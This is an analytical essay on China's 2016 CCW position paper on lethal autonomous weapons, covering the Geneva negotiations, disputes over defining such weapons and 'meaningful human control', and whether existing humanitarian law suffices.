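# China's 2016 position paper on lethal autonomous weapons

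## The Geneva conference and the paper China submitted

Lethal autonomous weapons systems, or LAWS, are weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention, though governments have no agreed definition of the term. In December 2016, China submitted a paper of about one page on these weapons, *The position paper submitted by the Chinese delegation to CCW 5th Review*, to a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) in Geneva. China wanted governments to agree on a definition before they discussed anything else. It rejected "meaningful human control", the proposed standard that people must keep real control over choosing targets and using force, as too vague for a definition. It also argued that existing law leaves a gap and supported a legally binding protocol on the use of LAWS, similar to the CCW's ban on blinding laser weapons.

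### A treaty made of protocols

The CCW dates from 1980 and had 123 parties at the time of the conference, including all five permanent members of the UN Security Council. Davis, Boulanin and colleagues describe it as an umbrella treaty in *Humanitarian arms control regimes*, a chapter of the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. The convention provides a general framework, and separate protocols contain the bans and restrictions. The original three cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect in the body, mines and booby traps, and incendiary weapons. Protocol IV, on blinding lasers, followed in 1995, and Protocol V, on explosive remnants of war, in 2003. A state can belong to the convention without joining every protocol, and a new protocol takes effect six months after twenty states have consented to it. A protocol on LAWS could therefore bind some CCW parties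 and not others. China had joined all five existing protocols, one of its diplomats told a UN General Assembly committee in October 2016, according to the *Correspondents’ Reports* (2016) of the Yearbook of International Humanitarian Law.

The CCW's protocols are part of international humanitarian law, which governs how armies may fight, whatever the reasons for the war. Its best-known texts are the Geneva Conventions of 1949 and their Additional Protocols of 1977, which are separate from the CCW's protocols. The rule of distinction requires attackers to distinguish combatants and military objects from civilians and civilian objects. The rule of proportionality forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. These rules apply to all weapons. A CCW protocol adds a rule for one kind of weapon that states consider too cruel or too indiscriminate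 to leave to the general rules.

The parties decide by consensus, so a single objector can block a proposal or weaken it. According to Davis and colleagues, for example, Germany proposed at the 2016 conference that experts discuss explosive weapons in densely populated areas, and the parties accepted a version of the idea only after removing both "explosive weapons" and "populated areas" from the text. Governments that wanted more than the CCW could deliver have sometimes negotiated outside it. After the parties adopted a weak protocol on landmines in 1996, Canada started talks that produced the Mine Ban Treaty of 1997. Norway did the same for cluster munitions a decade later.

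Every five years the parties hold a review conference to examine the treaty and consider proposals for new protocols. The fifth took place from 12 to 16 December 2016, with Ambassador Tehmina Janjua of Pakistan presiding.

### Three informal meetings

Autonomous weapons came up at the UN Human Rights Council in May 2013. That November the CCW parties agreed to take up the subject, by a consensus that the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2016), a coalition of non-governmental organisations seeking a ban, called a rare feat in disarmament diplomacy. Meetings of experts followed in May 2014, April 2015 and April 2016. France initiated and chaired the first, according to *Autonomous Weapon Diplomacy* (2016), an essay on the Geneva debates. At these informal meetings, governments and invited specialists exchanged views, and the chair reported on them in a personal capacity. The parties also empowered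 the 2016 meeting to agree by consensus on recommendations for the review conference.

China sent a large delegation to the April 2016 meeting. According to *Report on Activities* (Wareham, 2016), the Campaign's record of the meeting, China spent much of the week reacting to other states without disclosing its own position, as it had in earlier years. When ten countries presented their definitions of LAWS, China declined to offer one. It said the task was difficult and asked whether delegates could find something "agreeable to all" on matters such as the systems' functions, targets and scenarios of use.

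China said more about law. It saw some value in weapons reviews, in which a state checks whether its own new weapons would be lawful, but spoke of their "deficiencies" as "unilateral self-discipline mechanisms". In the session on ethics it repeated a proposal from 2015 "to preemptively ban certain evil weapons". On the last day it asked how anyone could ensure responsibility for faulty systems if programmers had to answer for their products. The December paper again raised the difficulty of defining LAWS, the weakness of weapons reviews and the problem of accountability, so it was less of a sudden change than it may have seemed. But China had not yet called for a protocol on LAWS. As late as 21 October 2016 it told the General Assembly committee only that it supported "continued and in-depth discussion" in an appropriate arms control framework.

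In April, states bargained hardest over what should follow the meeting. The chair, Ambassador Michael Biontino of Germany, went through four drafts and three rounds of off-the-record consultations before the meeting agreed that the review conference "may decide to establish" an open-ended Group of Governmental Experts (GGE). A GGE is the CCW's established formal working method. It is open to all interested states, and its key documents are translated. Earlier GGEs had led to negotiations on protocols, so campaigners wanted one and some governments were wary.

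China's attitude to a GGE changed over the year. Boulanin, who attended the meeting and wrote the yearbook's account of LAWS, observed that China and Russia expressed the strongest doubts about whether a GGE was the right format. At the end of the April meeting, China said it was dissatisfied with the recommendations but could accept them. *From killer robots to incendiary weapons* (Roele 2016) lists China among thirty states and organisations that explicitly endorsed a GGE when a preparatory committee met in early September. The United States and Russia still thought the step premature.

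### The paper as a document

The English text runs to between 500 and 600 words. In a short introduction China observes that "most states deny the existence of such systems", without adding whether it agrees. Four numbered points follow:

- **I.** Governments should first agree on the definition and scope of LAWS, including a strict definition of the human role.
- **II.** International humanitarian law should govern LAWS in principle, but its application is uncertain, and China supports a binding protocol on their use.
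- **III.** LAWS suit missions under nuclear, biological or chemical threat, but they make war easier to start and endanger civilians, so states should use them with caution for now.
- **IV.** Expert meetings on the subject should continue within the CCW.

The accessible English version is a plain-text copy in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and policy documents, which marks it as unofficial. AGORA dates it 12 December 2016, the opening day of the conference. The archive also classes the paper as "enacted" by the Chinese central government, which is misleading because a delegation's position paper states what a government wants from a negotiation. The paper has no force as Chinese law, and the conference did not adopt it.

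The paper also appears to have no UN document number. An annex to the United Nations' *Final Document of the Fifth Review Conference* (2016) lists seven numbered working papers, none of them from China. Two came from the chair of the April meeting, two from Cuba (one of them on autonomous weapons), and one each from Switzerland, the International Committee of the Red Cross and a group of UN and demining bodies. National papers could also circulate outside that series. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, posted a German paper on LAWS among "other documents", in English only and with no number. China's paper most likely had the same standing, in which case the UN did not translate it. It is unclear whether the delegation handed out its own Chinese text. This makes close reading slightly harder, because the English is rough in places (it cites "the 1949 Geneva Convention", although there are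 four) and there may be no official version in another language to check it against.

### What the conference decided

China spoke in the opening debate on 12 December and in both main committees the next day, according to the speaker lists in Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the Fifth CCW Review Conference* (2016). The second committee dealt with proposals for additional protocols, and Biontino presented the results of the April meeting there.

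By then the main obstacle to a GGE was Russia. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Moving forward in 2016* describes it as the only country that explicitly rejected formal talks that year, because it considered them premature without an agreed definition. Russia relented at the conference. On 16 December the parties adopted Decision 1, which established an open-ended GGE on "emerging technologies in the area of lethal autonomous weapons systems". The group was to meet for ten days in 2017 under Ambassador Amandeep Singh Gill of India and report to the parties' annual meeting that November. Under the April recommendations, it was to look for a working definition and examine a long list of topics, from the application of humanitarian law to the risk of an arms race, but it had no mandate to negotiate a protocol. Acheson (2016), in *Need more than “slow but steady” when lives are at stake*,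 complained that the parties had taken the smallest possible steps on each issue before them.

The GGE met for only five of the ten days. The parties had planned a first session for April 2017 if the money arrived by 1 March, and otherwise for 21–25 August. The April session was not held, and on 30 May Ambassador Matthew Rowland of the United Kingdom, who was to chair that year's annual meeting, announced that the August session was also cancelled because several states had not paid their dues. Brazil alone owed 86 percent of the arrears across four disarmament treaties and had last paid its CCW contributions in 2010, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Diplomatic Efforts to Address Killer Robots Falter* (2017). The GGE met from 13 to 17 November 2017, with 91 states present. The United Nations' *Final report* (2017) of the annual meeting, held a week later, records that the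 parties gave the group another ten days for 2018 and specified that it should work and adopt its report by consensus.

The evidence does not connect China's paper with the creation of the GGE, though both date from the same week. In point IV China welcomed the progress made so far and supported further discussion "in the form of expert meetings within the CCW framework", which could equally describe a GGE or a fourth informal meeting. The paper does not request a new body. By then the proposal for a GGE was eight months old and dozens of states already backed it. Russia was the government that had to change its mind. China's endorsement of the proposal in September, three months before the paper, may well have helped, given China's doubts in April.

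### How far the paper was a first

Several claims of novelty have attached themselves to the paper, and they do not all hold equally well.

Davis and colleagues and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots both describe the paper as China's first national position on LAWS. The earlier record supports this, since China did not submit a paper before the April 2016 meeting and did not state its position there. The Campaign slightly overstates the change when it writes that China "for the first time shared its views", because China had been sharing views orally since at least 2015. The paper was the first reasonably complete written statement of them.

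France, also a permanent member of the Security Council, submitted a paper on the subject before China did. It was one of five states that answered Biontino's request for policy papers ahead of the April 2016 meeting, along with Canada, the Holy See, Japan and Switzerland. At the meeting, the United Kingdom and the United States each provided a three-page statement, the British one on what a fully autonomous lethal weapon would be and the American one on "appropriate levels of human judgment". Both governments had therefore put their thinking in writing well before China did.

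The claim that China called for a new international instrument on LAWS for the first time comes from Human Rights Watch (2016) and from the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Formal talks should lead to killer robots ban* (2016). The two sources are hardly independent, since Human Rights Watch co-founded the Campaign and supplied its coordinator. Still, China's statements to UN bodies in April and October 2016 support the claim, as neither contains such a call. Only China's proposal to ban "certain evil weapons" complicates it, because China made the proposal at meetings about LAWS and a pre-emptive ban would presumably have needed a new legal text. But China did not name the weapons, at least in Wareham's brief record, and the remark falls well short of support for a specific protocol.

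The most politically significant claim is that China became the first permanent member of the Security Council to argue that autonomous weapons require new international law. Davis and colleagues and the Campaign both make this claim, and the positions of the other four members in 2016 are consistent with it. In April, France called a preventive ban premature and said humanitarian law was a relevant standard for the legal issues. The United Kingdom saw no need for a ban as long as states made sure that a weapon could be used lawfully before they approved it. The United States wanted the CCW to compile best practices for weapons reviews, and Russia resisted even formal talks. By the end of the conference, nineteen states had endorsed a ban on LAWS, five of them that week, but China was not among them.

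## What counts as an autonomous weapon, and what the human must do

In the first point of its 2016 paper, China called the definition and scope of LAWS "the precondition and basis for discussion on its other aspects". Taken literally, this meant governments had to agree on the definition and scope before they could discuss anything else, even the protocol China supported in its next point. China did not offer its own definition. In under 120 words, it listed three "core issues" for a definition to settle and four distinctions for setting the scope, but explained none of them.

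### The three core issues

China's first issue was "levels of autonomy and criteria for their determination". The phrase suggests a scale from weapons operated by hand to weapons that carry out a whole mission alone. But a weapon may be autonomous in only some of its functions. A drone may take off, navigate and land by itself but fire only on a person's order, while a gun fixed to a ship's deck may pick its own targets. The drone would probably score higher on a general scale of autonomy, although people worry more about weapons that choose their own targets. According to the Group of Governmental Experts on LAWS's *Chair’s summary of the discussion* (2018), delegations meeting that April similarly thought purely technical criteria insufficient and doubted that anyone could find the exact point at which autonomy becomes a problem.

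The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 contains the main American definition, which uses a single test instead of a scale. A weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator" (quoted in Congressional Research Service, 2025).

The second issue was how automation, autonomy and remote control differ. China did not define these terms. By the usual definitions, a remotely controlled weapon carries out decisions that a person makes at a distance and sends by radio, an automatic weapon responds to a fixed trigger in a fixed way, and an autonomous weapon selects its actions in circumstances its designers did not specify in advance.

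The boundaries between these categories are unclear. Landmines are among the simplest automatic weapons, yet UNODA's *What are LAWS?* counts them among weapons with autonomous functions because, once armed, they act without human help. One question at the April 2018 session was whether a highly automated cruise missile might some day count as an autonomous weapon. A single machine can also move between categories. Kania (2020), in *“AI Weapons” in Chinese Military Innovation*, points out that some Chinese drones now under remote control could be modified to operate with more autonomy, and that outsiders cannot judge the level of autonomy from appearance alone. Inspectors would have the same difficulty under any treaty that relied on these categories.

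The third issue, the human role, was the one on which China wanted "a strict definition". Military writers often distinguish a person "in the loop", who approves each attack, from a person "on the loop", who watches and can step in. This distinction leaves out everyone who acts earlier. For the April 2018 session, the GGE's chair sketched four stages at which people can exercise control: research and development; testing and review; deployment and command; and use, including the power to abort. A strict definition would have to specify the stages at which a person must act and what that person must be able to do, but China specified neither in 2016.

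### Four distinctions of scope

China also wanted governments to distinguish civilian from military uses, offensive from defensive, anti-personnel from "auxiliary", and lethal from non-lethal. It did not say which of these uses a treaty should cover, though military, offensive, anti-personnel and lethal uses are the obvious candidates.

The first distinction would protect civilian technology, since the software that steers a delivery drone can also steer a weapon. China raised this concern again in its April 2018 paper, opposing any prejudged outcome "which may impede the development of AI technology". Kania (2018), in *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, quotes the passage and observes that China's own policy of civil-military fusion blurs the boundary between civilian and military technology.

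The second would exempt missile-defence guns and similar systems, which UNODA lists among the most common weapons with autonomous functions. In submissions collected in the United Nations' *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024), several other states also proposed exempting certain anti-aircraft and missile defences. They argued that these systems are defensive, that their algorithms are deterministic (the same input always produces the same response), and that armies had used them for decades without legal controversy. The claim that they are defensive is the weakest of these, because a gun that protects a warship also protects it on the way to an attack.

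"Anti-personnel and auxiliary" is an odd pair, because the usual opposite of anti-personnel is anti-materiel. "Auxiliary" may refer to supporting tasks such as reconnaissance, or it may be a poor translation. China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), submitted to the GGE that July, instead pairs anti-equipment with anti-personnel weapons. In that paper, China discussed reconnaissance drones separately, arguing that autonomy outside the "killing chain" raises no humanitarian concern.

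China has been the most insistent on keeping the word "lethal". It told the UN in 2024 that dropping the word would confuse LAWS with autonomous weapons in general and stall the talks further. Several states disagreed in the same collection of submissions, arguing that lethality depends on how an army uses a weapon and that force that does not kill can still violate humanitarian law.

The 2016 paper applied all four distinctions to "uses", which complicates them because a machine can have more than one use. The same armed drone might guard a base one week and lead an assault the next, so the scope would change with the mission, while the definition described the machine. China did not explain how to reconcile the scope with the definition.

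### The objection to "meaningful human control"

China wrote that the strict definition of the human role could not give way to "such vague concepts as 'human judgement' or 'meaningful human control'". "Human judgement" was the American term. Since 2012, US Directive 3000.09 had required that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and American diplomats used the same formula in Geneva. Article 36, a British disarmament group named after the treaty article on weapons reviews, brought "meaningful human control" into the debate in 2013, and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots adopted it.

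Several organisations kept pressing for meaningful human control after China's paper. Article 36 (2018) welcomed the many states that wanted to focus the talks on human control over force, and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018) urged governments to draft text on the principles of meaningful human control. The International Committee of the Red Cross was still using the phrase at the Seventh Review Conference, in *Autonomous weapons* (2026).

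China gave no reason for its objection beyond the word "vague", but an obvious one is that two governments could sign a treaty requiring meaningful control and disagree about what counts as such control. Suppose an officer sends a munition to search twenty square kilometres for an hour and attack any tank it finds. The officer has judged the area, the time and the kind of target, but has seen none of the tanks. One government could consider this meaningful control while another does not. The range of terms at the April 2018 session supports China's objection. The chair's list of terms for further discussion contained six qualifiers, from "substantive" to "minimum indispensable extent of", and eight nouns, including control, judgment, supervision and validation, which can be combined into 48 different phrases.

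Supporters of a flexible standard can reply that the law of war already relies on such standards. No treaty puts a number on "excessive" civilian harm, yet China cites the principle of proportionality in the next point of its paper without objecting that it is vague. Governments can agree on a standard and work out what it requires afterwards, and by 2024 they had done some of this. States told the United Nations that human control required, among other things, enough information about the weapon and its surroundings, the ability to limit targets, duration, area and scale, and the ability to interrupt or deactivate the system. These requirements do not depend on a prior technical definition of autonomy.

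States were still negotiating the content, however. At least one told the UN that focusing on meaningful human control was not useful and that a single standard would be inappropriate. *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'* (Yu, 2026) cites anonymous sources who said that American and Russian diplomats spent the last fifteen hours of the GGE's September 2026 talks revising its text and removed a requirement that weapons operate in a "predictable and reliable" manner.

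China's objection therefore seems sound as advice on drafting, because a prohibition that other states must apply needs to specify more than "meaningful" control. It is a weaker reason to settle definitions before discussing control, because limits on area and duration can make the standard precise without agreement on what autonomy is.

China may have softened its line by April 2018, when the chair noted a call for the two concepts to be "further elaborated and clarified", which is milder than ruling them out. The chair did not name the speaker, but it was probably China, because the same passage contains a warning about killing caused by "breakaway" from human control, and Kania quotes nearly identical words from China's paper of that month.

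### Whether a definition has to come first

Armies can obey a ban only if they know what it forbids. Without a shared definition, delegations also struggle to agree, because one government may have a naval gun in mind and another a future robot. In April 2018 some delegations held that LAWS did not yet exist and others that they did, and the GGE was still debating whether its mandate covered close-in guns. China added in 2022 that, because the technology has both civilian and military uses, a broader discussion brings in more concerns and disagreements and makes an outcome harder to reach.

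Requiring a definition first is a problem because the CCW works by consensus. Any party can hold up everything else by refusing to agree on a definition, without admitting that it opposes a treaty. In 2016, Russia based its objection to formal talks on the lack of a definition. Some delegations argued in 2018 that "policy should drive definitions", meaning that governments should first decide what they want to prevent and then find words that cover it. Several states told the UN in 2024 that negotiations could begin without an exact definition, and some thought negotiators could agree on one while drafting the prohibitions.

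The record since 2016 supports the critics more. The GGE did not reach even provisional consensus on a characterisation until November 2024, when it settled on a system that can identify or select a target and engage it "without intervention by a human user in the execution of these tasks". That did not satisfy China, which told a General Assembly committee in October 2025 that it would support negotiating a treaty "when the conditions are mature", with prior consensus on characterisation and scope. By early September 2026, 76 states, 70 of them CCW parties, had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the GGE's text, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The GGE adopted its final report on 4 September, as EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) recounts.

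Løvold (2026) reported in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that Russia refused the word "negotiate" at the November 2026 review conference, and the parties agreed only to "elaborate" an instrument. Russia's refusal, rather than a dispute over definitions, stopped negotiations in the end. The delay also does not prove that China demanded a definition in order to cause it, since a government that sincerely wanted a narrow, workable ban might have asked for the same thing.

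### Five traits

China answered its own call in April 2018, in a position paper for the GGE that listed five characteristics of LAWS. It repeated them almost word for word in 2022:

1. Lethality, meaning a sufficient lethal payload and means.
2. Autonomy, meaning no human intervention or control "during the entire process of executing a task".
3. Impossibility of termination, meaning that nobody can stop the weapon once it has started.
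4. Indiscriminate killing ("indiscriminate effect" in 2018), meaning that the weapon kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
5. Evolution, meaning that the weapon learns from its environment and expands its capabilities beyond human expectations.

In 2018 the five traits described LAWS as a whole, so a weapon that lacked any one of them was not a LAWS. In 2022 China kept nearly the same wording but applied it to a smaller class, "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, and proposed that governments consider prohibiting systems with all five traits. It called a second class "acceptable". These weapons may be highly autonomous, but they are always under human control, can be suspended at any time, and comply with humanitarian law. China wanted states to regulate this class, with each country choosing its own measures. The change brought many more weapons into the discussion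 but did not widen the proposed ban.

In the 2022 text, China wrote that the characteristics of unacceptable weapons were "not limited to" the five it listed. If a weapon must have every trait on the list to be banned, each addition would make the ban narrower. China also encouraged "more specific evaluation criteria on autonomy and evolution", but it had still not proposed any, nearly six years after asking for criteria to determine levels of autonomy.

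### Four weapons put through the test

The following classification is an illustration. It applies China's wording to four simplified weapons, and neither China nor the GGE has endorsed the results.

| Weapon | Lethal | No human control during the task | Nobody can stop it | Kills indiscriminately | Evolves beyond expectations | Banned? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remotely piloted armed drone | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
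| Ship's automatic close-in gun | Yes | Arguable | No | No | No | No |
| Radar-seeking loitering munition without recall | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Learning armed drone that an operator can abort | Yes | Arguable | No | No | Yes | No |

A piloted drone is clearly not an autonomous weapon, since a person flies it and decides when to fire. A ship's close-in gun shoots at incoming missiles faster than a sailor could approve each burst, so a given engagement may involve no human intervention. But the crew switches the gun on, watches it and can switch it off. The gun fires only at objects that match set parameters, and it does not learn.

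The loitering munition circles over an area until it detects an enemy radar and then dives into it. After launch nobody controls it or can call it back, so it has three of the five traits. The ban does not cover it because it looks for one kind of target and does not change its own behaviour. It arguably attacks regardless of "conditions", since it would hit a radar next to a hospital as readily as one in a desert, but it would still lack the fifth trait. It also fails China's standard for acceptable weapons, which requires that people be able to suspend them at any time, so it fits neither of China's two categories.

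The learning drone might change in ways its makers did not foresee, perhaps the most alarming property on the list. An abort button is enough to keep the drone out of the banned class. It is less clear whether it would be acceptable, because China also requires acceptable weapons to be reliable and manageable.

A weapon with all five traits would have to kill indiscriminately, be impossible to stop and keep expanding its abilities in the field. Kania doubts that any military wants a weapon that its operators cannot terminate. That is a little too sweeping, since armies use artillery shells, which cannot be called back either, but few armies would want one that was also indiscriminate and kept changing.

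The definition has to require some combination of the traits, because if any one were enough, a ban would cover most of the world's arsenals for their lethality alone. A ban on weapons with the first three traits would cover the loitering munition but not the other three examples, so the definition is narrow mostly because of the last two traits. The fourth trait describes conduct that the rule of distinction already forbids.

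### A narrow ban and China's case for it

In the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), Gerald Mako, a researcher at the Cambridge Central Asia Forum, argues that China has drawn a "remarkably narrow line" around what it would prohibit, because a system must show all five characteristics at once. Many emerging weapons fall outside that line, including many that China is developing, and some of them might still fail to distinguish civilians from combatants. Mako found the threshold unchanged in China's contributions through the GGE sessions of 2025. Kania had reached a similar conclusion about the 2018 version, and noted that the Chinese military's own dictionary was much broader in its 2011 entry for an "artificial intelligence weapon", which covered any weapon that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy enemy targets automatically.

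China's stated defence is that general prohibitions would go too far. A weapon works through a chain of steps, from observation to action, and autonomy at some of them need not make it indiscriminate. China therefore wrote in 2022 that general bans or restrictions could "undermine the legitimate defense capabilities of countries" and even their right to peaceful use of the technology. This is a reasonable case against banning every weapon with an autonomous function. Such a ban would cover close-in guns, for instance, which protect crews from missiles that people are too slow to stop. The argument is a much weaker justification for a threshold of five traits, because many governments that want a treaty also propose two tiers, with prohibitions for some systems and regulation for the rest. They would prohibit a different set of systems, for example those without human control suited to the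 context.

Some Chinese diplomats dispute that the definition is narrow. Researchers quoted in *China's position on autonomous weapons* judged its threshold "extremely high", but the delegates they interviewed expected rapid progress to soon produce weapons with no human oversight, especially in advanced countries such as the United States. If the delegates are right, the second trait would become common, but the ban would still apply only to weapons that also had the other four.

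### "Always under human control"

Mako also writes that China has held to a clear line in the GGE that LAWS must stay under "Meaningful Human Control". China's written positions do not support that wording. In 2016 China rejected the phrase by name. China Daily, summarising China's December 2021 position paper, wrote that weapons must remain "under human control", without "meaningful". China used "always under human control" for acceptable weapons in 2022 and for military AI in its 2024 submission to the UN. China's *Working paper* (2025), written for that November's meeting of the CCW parties, discusses LAWS without mentioning human control. Chinese delegates may have used the longer phrase in oral statements, but Mako quotes no example of it, only the words "always under human control".

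The missing adjective matters because the two standards can require different things of an operator. Mako defines meaningful human control as enough human oversight, judgment and accountability over a weapon's critical functions, above all the choice of targets and the attack itself. China's fullest account of control, in the 2022 paper, requires that people be able to suspend the weapon at any time and that it be secure, reliable and lawful in use, but does not require a person to choose or approve the target. Elsewhere in the article, Mako likewise places China's position closer to supervision "on the loop" than to human approval of every attack. An operator who can abort the learning drone's attack at any time, but never sees what it is about to hit, could satisfy China's requirement without satisfying the campaigners'.

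## Whether existing law is enough

In the second point of its 2016 paper, China turned from what LAWS are to the law that already applies to them. It argued in about 150 words that this law leaves a gap. The argument has six steps:

1. Humanitarian law should govern the use of LAWS "in principle".
2. It is "doubtful" whether LAWS are capable of distinction.
3. LAWS are "incapable of proportionate decisions".
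4. It is difficult to hold anyone accountable for their use.
5. National weapons reviews help, but they vary from state to state and their results do not bind.
6. There is therefore a "legal gap", which a binding protocol on use should fill.

China gave no evidence for these steps and did not explain how the gap follows from them.

### The rules on the battlefield

Hardly any government disputes that humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons. China named the principles of distinction, proportionality and "restriction", which limits the weapons and methods that the parties to a war may choose. The difficulty lies in having a machine apply these principles.

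An armed drone searching a village for militiamen who wear no uniform must be able to tell someone carrying a rifle from someone carrying a shovel to respect distinction. It must also hold fire when a fighter drops the rifle and surrenders, because the law protects people who surrender. The same drone would have a much easier task if it were looking only for tanks in an empty desert. The ability to distinguish depends on the surroundings as well as the machine, so "doubtful" fits the village case better than the desert one.

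Proportionality requires comparing two unlike things, civilian harm and military advantage. Suppose a mortar crew fires from the roof of a building where ten civilians are sheltering. While the mortar is shelling troops retreating across a bridge, destroying the mortar may justify some risk to the civilians. An hour later, once the troops are safe, the same strike could be excessive. Software might estimate how many people are in the building, but the value of destroying the mortar depends on the commander's plan.

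China was blunter on proportionality than on distinction, and at least one later Chinese account agrees with it. *Legal regulation of AI weapons under international humanitarian law*, a 2019 ICRC blog post that offers a Chinese perspective and not the committee's own policy, casts doubt on whether AI weapons can respect proportionality, because they can hardly recognise a person's willingness to fight or understand the cultural and religious value of an object. But a commander can make the decision instead, weighing harm against advantage before launch as artillery officers do, provided the weapon stays in a small area for a short time. The longer it roams, the less reliable that judgement becomes, because a bus full of refugees may stop outside the target building after the launch.

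If an autonomous weapon destroys an ambulance, it may be hard to hold anyone accountable. The commander, who did not order that, and the programmers, who may have written the code years earlier, may both have lacked the intent or knowledge that war crimes generally require. According to the same blog post, many Chinese researchers hold the end users primarily responsible. If nobody controls the weapon, the post assigns criminal responsibility to whoever decided to use it, normally senior commanders and civilian officials, and also holds their state responsible for serious violations. The United States' *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2020) says that doctrine and procedures set standards for commanders and operators, who can then be held to account under domestic law. Both approaches identify people to hold responsible, but this is harder when a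 commander followed every procedure and the weapon did something nobody foresaw.

Weapons reviews are meant to catch such problems before a weapon enters service. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I obliges a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The blog post lists four things to check:

- whether a specific treaty bans the weapon;
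- whether it causes unnecessary suffering or severe and lasting environmental damage;
- whether its effects are likely to be indiscriminate;
- whether it accords with the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience, a standard known as the Martens Clause.

None of these directly concerns who, or what, selects the target.

China's complaint that reviews vary was well founded. The disarmament group Article 36 (2016) wrote in a briefing for the April 2016 meeting that fewer than thirty states were known to have a review process, and only some of them considered human rights law. States did not have to disclose their reviews, no international body oversaw them, and the group said there was a lack of evidence that reviews had ever kept a problematic weapon out of service.

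The complaint about "no binding legal force" is less exact. Every party to the Additional Protocol, including China, must carry out reviews, but the result of a review binds no other state, so one state may reject a weapon that another approves. The status of reviews was still disputed in January 2026, when Human Rights Watch, in its *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026), objected to a passage in the GGE's draft that introduced such measures as "in addition to" states' legal obligations. It pointed out that reviews are already a legal obligation for many states.

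### A breach or a gap

Most of China's premises, even if true, do not establish a gap in existing law. Humanitarian law already prohibits indiscriminate attacks. An army that sent a drone into a village, knowing it could not tell fighters from farmers, would break that law. So would a commander who launched a weapon at a mortar without anyone weighing the harm to civilians nearby. The worse a weapon is at identifying civilians or weighing harm to them, the more clearly existing law forbids its use.

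The British government took roughly this position in 2013, when it described the law on weapons as "such as to prevent that development". The campaign group Article 36 quoted the statement and asked the government to clarify whether it thought existing law prevented fully autonomous weapons or only regulated them. Human Rights Watch's *Statement on International Humanitarian Law, CCW meeting on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (Docherty, 2014) called the weapons' inability to comply with existing law a major problem and new law the best solution. The campaigners' argument had a similar problem, because existing law already covers a weapon that cannot comply with it.

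A better argument for the gap would hold even if machines performed well. Distinction and proportionality assume that someone is making a judgment, but the rules do not state that this must be a person, or how closely a person must supervise a machine. For this reason, Article 36 (2015) told the CCW parties that weapons reviews were not a sufficient response. In *CCW Informal Meeting of Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2015), the US delegation accepted the factual part of this argument, saying that no specific provision of humanitarian law prohibits or restricts autonomy in weapons. The delegation apparently did not see this as a defect, though campaigners regarded it as the gap. If engineers built a drone that distinguished civilians from combatants better than any soldier, China's argument that machines are incapable of this would fail, but the law would still not settle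 whether a person must make the decision to kill.

National reviews also cannot settle how reliably a weapon must tell civilians from fighters. One state might approve a drone that mistakes one farmer in a hundred for a fighter, while another allows only one in ten thousand, and both could claim to respect the principle of distinction. A protocol could set a common test, which would be an advantage. But the problem is not unique to LAWS, since states also disagree about how much risk to civilians is acceptable with ordinary bombs.

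The accountability premise only partly supports the claim that existing law has a gap. A missile with a faulty fin can hit an ambulance without anyone having committed a crime, and few people would conclude that missiles need their own treaty. The worry with autonomous weapons is that unforeseeable choices could become routine. The state would still be responsible, but commanders would have less personal reason to be careful. New rules could reduce this problem by setting duties in advance, such as requiring a named officer to approve the area and duration of each mission. The Chinese blog post found that existing law "does not fully respond" to the problem, so it proposed something similar for designers, a convention with design standards for AI weapons.

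The history of the CCW is also an argument for specific rules. States created it because they thought the general rules needed supplementing for particular weapons. In *Existing law is not sufficient*, written during the 2016 conference, Acheson (2016) complained that governments were claiming existing law was sufficient as an excuse for not acting on incendiary weapons, mines and explosive weapons in towns. Acheson argued that specific rules give substance to general ones. The examples, which include the bombing of Aleppo and of weddings in Yemen, are open to the same objection as China's premises, because a government that ignores the general rules can ignore a protocol too. They are more persuasive against governments that cause such harm while insisting that they comply with the law, since clearer rules would make that claim harder to defend.

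China's conclusion is sounder than its argument. Existing law does not address the human role, which China wanted to define strictly in its first point but did not mention in its second.

### Who thought existing law sufficient in 2016

The United Kingdom made the fullest case against new law. In a May 2016 letter to campaigners, reproduced in Article 36's *UK should clarify policy, support new law on autonomous weapons* (2016), Foreign Office minister Tobias Ellwood wrote that humanitarian law was sufficient both for assessing future weapons and for regulating their use. He called weapons reviews "the correct vehicle" for the assessment. He also feared that negotiating a treaty would undermine the existing rules by suggesting that they were inadequate, and thought it too soon to ban something "we simply cannot define". He dismissed "meaningful human control" as almost entirely subjective.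 Britain shared China's complaints about definitions and vague language but drew the opposite conclusion about a treaty.

The Americans were less explicit that year. At the April meeting, Meier's *U.S. Supports Continued Substantive Discussion of LAWS in the CCW* (2016) asked for a non-binding document on best practices for weapons reviews, which would make reviews more consistent between states. This would have addressed half of China's complaint about reviews, since states could have followed a common method but still reached different results. A year later the United States' *Characteristics of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2017) called the law of war "a robust and coherent system of regulation" for the use of weapons.

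In its statement on the second day of the conference, *Fifth Review Conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2016), the European Union wanted the GGE to study the application of existing law and compliance with it. This work could lead to best practices, including on weapons reviews, but the EU did not rule out another outcome.

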